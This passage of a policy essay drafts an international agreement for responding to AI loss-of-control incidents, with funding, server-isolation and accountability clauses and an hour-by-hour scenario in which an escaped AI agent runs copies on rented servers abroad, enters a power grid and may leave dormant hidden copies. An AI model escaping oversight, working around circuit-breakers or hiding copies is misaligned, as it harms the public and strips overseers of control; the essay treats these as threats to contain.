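Four hours may still be too long. Participants at a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Shorter deadlines would not solve this, because officials need time to check a report. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, like the systems that halt a stock market or shut down a reactor. Developers and hosting companies would have to install these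 before an incident. The deadlines would matter if the circuit-breakers failed or an agent was working around them.

#### Capability

> The Office must keep a response team on duty at all hours. Each member state must name a contact who can always be reached, and must list the specialists and equipment it could lend. The Office and each state must rehearse together every year, and an outside reviewer must publish the result.

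The clusters had a readiness target but little proof that they had met it. Stoddard and colleagues report that clusters were supposed to be able to handle three new emergencies a year, each affecting 500,000 people, including two at the same time. WFP said its logistics cluster could do this, but no simulation had tested the claim.

The yearly rehearsal would be such a test. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers further questions for a reviewer: whether a country's emergency plan covers AI, whether its agencies have agreed how to work together, whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether anyone reviews incidents afterwards. These criteria measure preparation, so a country could meet all of them and still respond badly.

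Countries with poor relations can rehearse too. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers who practised for an earthquake and developed a joint procedure. But an earthquake is politically easier to rehearse for than an AI disaster, because neither government would have caused it.

Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, and a public office would struggle to hire them. It could borrow them under contracts signed in advance, as WHO hired outside medical teams in Mosul. A specialist borrowed from one company might learn a rival's secrets, so the contracts would need strict confidentiality rules. Even a skilled team may have no technique that works against a particular system.

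#### Money

> Each developer must pay the Office 0.1% of its yearly revenue from frontier AI. The Office must pay for a response before anyone settles who was at fault. The developer that lost control must then repay it. If that developer cannot pay, the Office must charge the others up to $500 million. Member states must share any further cost. A lack of money excuses the Office only when all these sources have run out.

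These sources replace the donors on whom cluster leads depend. The oil industry has paid for decades into a common pool, the IOPC Funds, which governments run to compensate victims of tanker spills. A ship's owner pays first, even without fault, up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage, and companies that receive oil by sea finance the next layer of compensation (IOPC Funds, 2023). By March 2025, 122 states had joined the main fund (IOPC Funds, 2025).

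Governments report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of oil in a year, and those companies normally pay the levy directly to the fund (IOPC Funds, 2025). For 2025, the fund's general levy was £8 million on about 1.4 billion tonnes, or roughly half a penny per tonne, so a company just above the threshold would owe about £830.

After a large spill, the fund sets up a separate account and charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so a company cannot reduce its bill by receiving less afterwards. The fund collected £118 million after the tanker *Erika* sank in 1999, and later returned £51.2 million it had not needed. The draft's second charge on developers could work the same way, based on their revenue in the year before the incident.

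The draft can borrow the formula for the member states' share from the joint layer of nuclear liability. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, states divide this €300 million layer by giving 35% weight to the size of their economies and 65% to their nuclear capacity. A state with 20% of the members' combined economy and half of their nuclear capacity would pay 39.5%, or €118.5 million. An AI agreement could replace nuclear capacity with revenue from frontier AI, so that countries that earn more from the industry would pay more.

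Careful developers would object to paying for careless ones. The duty to repay partly addresses this objection, because the developer that lost control bears the cost for as long as it can pay. A levy based on risk would be fairer and would reduce moral hazard, but risk is harder to measure than a quantity of oil.

#### Access

> When the Office asks a member state to isolate named servers, the state must answer within one hour. If it agrees, it must order the hosting company to isolate them and keep a copy of the data. If it refuses, it must give the other members its reasons. If a developer refuses to cooperate, its home state and the Office must still carry out their own duties.

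In the humanitarian system, lack of access excuses the provider of last resort from acting. The last sentence of this clause removes that excuse when a developer is blocking access. The rest of the clause draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster.

Under the IAEA convention, a country can ask for help even if the accident happened elsewhere. Other countries must promptly decide whether they can help and on what terms, but they don't have to help. Each country keeps contacts available at all times. The country that asked for help directs the foreign teams on its territory, makes it easier for them to enter, and generally protects them from legal claims.

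The draft keeps the prompt decision but has to change where the help takes place. After a nuclear accident, foreign teams come to the country that needs them, whereas a country attacked by an escaped AI may need officials abroad to switch off a server. The draft therefore has the Office send requests to host states and leaves enforcement to their own police and regulators.

The promise only obliges governments to answer within an hour, though they may still see the deadline as a threat to their sovereignty. Without such an agreement, a country under attack may break into the foreign servers itself. Gruetzemacher similarly expects that governments will have to choose between coordinating and violating one another's sovereignty.

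A host state may also worry about claims from customers whose servers it isolates by mistake. The Office could cover those claims from its reserve if the state acted in good faith. Naming individual servers in each request should reduce mistakes.

#### Answerability

> An independent panel must publish a report within 90 days of every response. If a developer, a state or the Office missed a deadline, it must explain why. If the panel rejects a developer's or a state's explanation, it may increase that party's share of the costs. If it rejects the Office's explanation, the member states must vote on whether to replace the Office's director.

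The panel would check explanations, which the IASC assigned nobody to do. *The Crowd in the Machine* recommends adopting a common definition of a reportable incident, preserving evidence and agreeing on terms for independent access to it. Without these measures, the panel would depend on the developer's account, as METR and Redwood Research largely did after the Hugging Face attack.

Attackers could learn from a full public report how to repeat an incident, so the panel would have to withhold some technical details. It should still publish who missed which deadline, information that Australians could not get from their government's secret review.

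A powerful state might ignore the panel's bill. The IAEA convention sends unresolved disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but allows a state to opt out of this when it joins. A similar opt-out would attract more members to an AI agreement, but the panel would have the least power over the states most able to resist it. Perhaps the best compromise is to make the bill binding but cap it in advance, so that governments know the most they could owe.

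### An illustrative budget

Suppose that frontier AI developers earn $100 billion a year between them and that each member of the Office's team costs $500,000, including equipment.

| Item | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the levy | 0.1% of $100 billion | $100 million |
| Standing team | 100 people at $500,000 each | $50 million |
| Left for reserves | $100 million minus $50 million | $50 million |

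A team of 100 would have only about 20 people on duty at any time, because it takes about five people to fill one post day and night, allowing for holidays and illness. Those on duty could trace servers and call governments, but they would need to hire help for a large incident.

The budget also depends on the industry's revenue. If revenue halved, the levy would pay for the team and leave nothing for reserves. The Office should therefore save unspent money in good years. After two years without an incident, it would have $100 million in reserve, before interest.

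### One incident, hour by hour

A developer in Country A loses control of an AI agent. The developer stops every copy on its own machines, but 1,000 copies are still running on rented servers: 500 in Country A, 300 in Country B and 200 in Country C. All three countries have signed the agreement. For simplicity, we assume the agent makes no new copies during the first eight hours.

| Hour | What happens | Known copies running |
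|---|---|---|
| 0 | A power company in Country B reports that AI agents are inside its control systems. The Office warns every member state. | 1,000 |
| 1 | The developer recognises the agents as its own. It says it cannot reach the rented servers, so Country A's two hours begin early. | 1,000 |
| 3 | Hosting companies in Country A have isolated their servers on the government's orders. Country A tells the Office that it has no authority abroad. The Office asks Countries B and C to isolate the remaining servers. | 500 |
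| 4 | Country B has isolated its servers. Country C refuses because a hospital uses the same machines. | 200 |
| 6 | The Office has paid another company to take over the hospital's computing. Country C changes its answer. | 200 |
| 8 | The hosting company in Country C has isolated its servers. | 0 |

The incident falls within the scope clause because it threatens the power supply, and a long blackout could plausibly kill more than 50 people. The trigger starts with the victim's report, an hour before the developer has confirmed anything. Between hours 4 and 6, the Office finds out why a partner cannot act and pays to remove the obstacle, as a good cluster lead would.

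The response continues after hour 8. Gruetzemacher separates containment from neutralising the threat, and warns that a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. If the authorities reconnected the servers too early, the attack could begin again. Suppose the Office hires specialists, who spend three days searching for hidden copies. The specialists cost $6 million, the hospital's move costs $2 million, and claims from customers cut off by mistake come to $12 million.

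This total of $20 million would leave $30 million of one year's reserve. The developer then has to repay the $20 million. If it has gone bankrupt, the Office charges the other developers instead, at about 0.02% of their revenue if the industry still earned about $100 billion.

Some of this would probably have happened without the Office. Country A had good reason to act against a company on its own territory, and Country B was under attack. The Office made the most difference in Country C, which was unharmed and might otherwise have spent days deciding whether to disconnect a hospital to protect a foreign power company.

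### Where the plan still fails

If Country C kept refusing, the Office would have no right to enter its territory or break into its servers. If the 200 remaining copies started to double every six hours from hour 6, there would be 1,600 by hour 24, more than at the beginning. The other countries could block internet traffic from Country C, but that would also cut off its citizens, and the agents might find another route. The panel could later send Country C a larger bill, but that would come too late to help the power company that night.

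The Office could then only keep asking for consent, as UNICEF does when a road is blocked. The draft gives the Office more money and firmer deadlines than a cluster lead has, but no wording can force a government to consent.

A country that never joined would not have to answer the Office or pay it. The United States and China produce most of the world's notable AI models, and neither signed the Paris Declaration. The nine countries that did sign could agree to protect victims and isolate servers on their own territory, but they could not make the American or Chinese government restrain a developer at home. The levy would also raise less, unless members charged foreign developers on their earnings in member countries, which might start a trade dispute.

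The time limit cannot start until somebody notices the incident, so the draft would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited after documenting the Medicare breach, but not the 55 days before that. It would also help little once an agent is beyond recovery, so governments would still need to protect essential services beforehand.

The order of responsibility breaks down if a government runs the escaped system itself, for example in its armed forces. The developer would then also be the home state, which would have strong reasons to keep the incident secret. The Office could still act on a victim's report, but it might have to look for the servers without help from the only people who knew where they were.
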